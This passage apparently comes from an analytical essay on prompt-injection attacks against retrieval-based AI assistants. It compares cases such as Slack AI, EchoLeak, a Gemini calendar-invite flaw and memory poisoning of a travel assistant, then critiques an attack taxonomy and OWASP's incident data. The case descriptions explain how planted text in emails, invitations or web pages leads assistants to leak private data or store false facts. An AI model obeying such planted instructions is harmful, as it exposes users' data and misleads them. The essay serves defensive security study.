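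False figures can also spread without further effort by the attacker. If the executive saves Copilot's answer in a new report, Copilot may later retrieve that report as a source, and the executive will have unknowingly supplied poisoned text. The researchers propose checking documents more carefully, tightening access control and managing stored copies better.

### An attack under someone else's rights

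A flaw in Google's assistant Gemini followed the same pattern as the Slack and Microsoft cases. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack by the security firm Miggo that began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the recipient asked about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. With the settings many companies use, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

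| Case | Who could plant text | What brought it into the context | How private data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Any member of the workspace | A question about an API key | A link that the user clicked |
| EchoLeak | Anyone able to send an email | Copilot reading the email | An automatic request for an image |
| Gemini | Anyone able to send an invitation | A question about the day's meetings | A calendar event that the attacker could read |
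| ReLeak | Anyone able to send an email | An ordinary request to Copilot | An image, a generated file or code |
| ConfusedPilot | An employee using the shared drive | A question about sales | No data went to the attacker |

In four of the five cases, someone with no right to the data planted text, a legitimate user's request brought that text into the context, and the data left the system under that user's access rights. The same could happen in the hospital. Suppose a supplier's repair report contains an instruction to copy personal details into a web address, and a human resources manager asks about the nurse who reported the fault. The search returns the repair report and the nurse's file, d5. The manager may read both, but the supplier receives the nurse's home address.

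*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes the underlying conditions as a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An operator can stop this kind of theft by removing any one of them. Blocking outgoing data would not have helped the executive in *ConfusedPilot*, because false figures only have to reach the user.

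Some attacks steal data without a planted document. In SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot from June 2026, the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing the attacker's query. Copilot runs the query and searches the victim's mailbox, calendar and company files, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The attacker supplies the query, as the definition of exfiltration requires, but it runs under the victim's identity, so ControlNET would compare it with the victim's earlier queries, not the attacker's.

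### Do the classes describe steps instead of whole attacks?

A defender of the five-class scheme could reply that an analyst can label each step of an attack separately, as in the Slack AI table, and record a hijacking followed by an exfiltration. This works well for the planted text, which closely fits Yao and colleagues' description of hijacking, but the theft is harder to classify.

Their formula for exfiltration counts only private documents that the attacker recovers by sending queries. The Slack AI attacker sent none, so the theft of the key scores zero. The formula for unauthorised access also starts from the attacker's queries, so it has the same problem.

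A definition that covers these cases has to let the attacker choose what to plant instead of what to ask. Let Γ be the planted text, U the ordinary queries of other users, and D_a the documents that the attacker may read. If ℓ(Γ, U) is the set of documents whose content reaches the attacker, the attacker's aim is:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \left|\,\ell(\Gamma, U) \cap (D \setminus D_a)\right|$$

For Slack AI, the set contains the message with the key, so the attack scores 1. The attacker cannot control U and must wait for somebody to ask a suitable question. This makes the theft less certain than with a direct query, but no suspicious request comes from the attacker's own account.

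The new formula also accounts for who receives the data. Showing the key to the user who asked for it was correct, but putting the same key into a link to the attacker's server leaked it. A check that looks only for secrets in the answer would treat both cases the same. It would also have to examine where each link, image or file sends its contents.

Labelling the steps also leaves out how they depend on each other. Each step of the Slack AI attack looks fairly harmless alone: a member posts in a public channel, a user searches for a key, and an assistant displays a link. A log with one hijacking and one exfiltration would not show that the first made the second possible, so the hospital might treat them as two unrelated problems. The reply succeeds only if the scheme stops requiring thieves to query and the analyst records the order of events, as ATLAS does.

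### How memory and tools lengthen the chain

Tools give an attacker more ways to get data out. Gemini could leak the meetings because it could create calendar events, and one of the ReLeak attacks relied on Copilot's ability to run code. Each tool may be safe by itself. Creating a calendar event is routine, and it leaked the meetings only because other people could read the event.

Links between products have a similar effect. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, which used ChatGPT's connections to other applications to extract data without a click. It also covers Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which the attacker's server kept sending new instructions after the victim's single click. Each instruction could depend on the previous answer, so the chain had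 no fixed length, and inspecting the opening prompt could not show what the attacker would take. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security firm Forcepoint demonstrated this with a travel assistant that remembers booking instructions. A browsing tool extracted all the text on a web page, including some that human readers could not see, and the assistant stored the hidden text as a useful fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake company.

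The chain stores content first on the web page and then in memory, so deleting the page would not remove the memory. The first step could count as knowledge poisoning under the five-class scheme, but the second would be hard to classify because the assistant itself wrote the false fact into the store. A defender who checked only write permissions would find nothing wrong.

Persistence also gives the attacker more chances. Suppose a planted memory is relevant to 5% of a user's conversations. If it lasted for one conversation, it would have a 5% chance of affecting an answer, but over 60 independent conversations, the chance that it comes up at least once is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

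CoSnitch, an August 2026 attack on Copilot, combined several classes. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, researchers at the security firm Varonis repeatedly asked Copilot about itself and found a chain of flaws that let an attacker leak data using malicious links and lasting changes to Copilot's memory. Reconnaissance came before exfiltration, the order Yao and colleagues assume. One case doesn't show that attackers usually need reconnaissance to steal data, and the Slack AI attack didn't require the attacker to question the assistant first. Microsoft patched the Copilot flaws on its own servers.

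### What incident records miss

For its 2026 list, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with incident records for the first time. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the same figures.

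Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on the incident data alone it would have missed the top ten. It stayed first partly because the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. To illustrate with invented scores out of 10, if prompt injection got 10 from the vote and 1 from the incidents, and another risk got 7 and 9, prompt injection would win by 7.75 to 7.5. With equal weights, it would lose by 5.5 to 8.

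In a report quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defends the result by arguing that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident data would also show a low count if attackers rarely used prompt injection, or if databases recorded it under other names.

Some evidence suggests that databases do record it under other names. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) studied 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related software. The advisories had no field to show whether a language model played a part in the flaw. Most described familiar programming errors, such as running untrusted text as a command. These descriptions were correct but left out how an attacker could use a prompt to reach the error.

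Two of the researchers then labelled 100 of the advisories with OWASP's 2025 categories and found prompt injection in 18. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 before discussing their differences, which suggests that trained people can apply OWASP's categories fairly consistently when they may choose more than one. They gave 37 of the advisories several labels. At least 13 of the 18 prompt injections also involved unsafe handling of the model's output or an agent with too much power. In a database that allowed only one label per flaw, those 13 could easily have appeared under another category.

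The sample provides little evidence about retrieval, since only one advisory involved vector and embedding weaknesses. None involved system prompt leakage or misinformation. GitHub's advisories cover open-source packages, so flaws in hosted products such as Slack AI and Copilot would usually fall outside the study.

Records of those products can also lack detail. The EchoLeak entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, names Microsoft 365 Copilot but gives the affected version as a dash, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows. When Cato published ReLeak, two of its three CVE entries were still placeholders with no details. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Microsoft described SearchLeak as a command injection, a term programmers used long before language models existed. Someone counting prompt injections by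 name could miss all three attacks.

Counts of "incidents" also combine flaws with actual harm. OWASP drew on vulnerability databases, so its total probably includes many flaws that researchers found before any criminal did. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top in the incident data. Some of the false answers counted there could have come from poisoned documents instead of the model's own mistakes.

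Successful thefts may never be recorded in any database, because a victim who saw only a normal answer would have nothing to report. Slack AI's answer did not cite the attacker's message, and neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak required the victim to click on anything.
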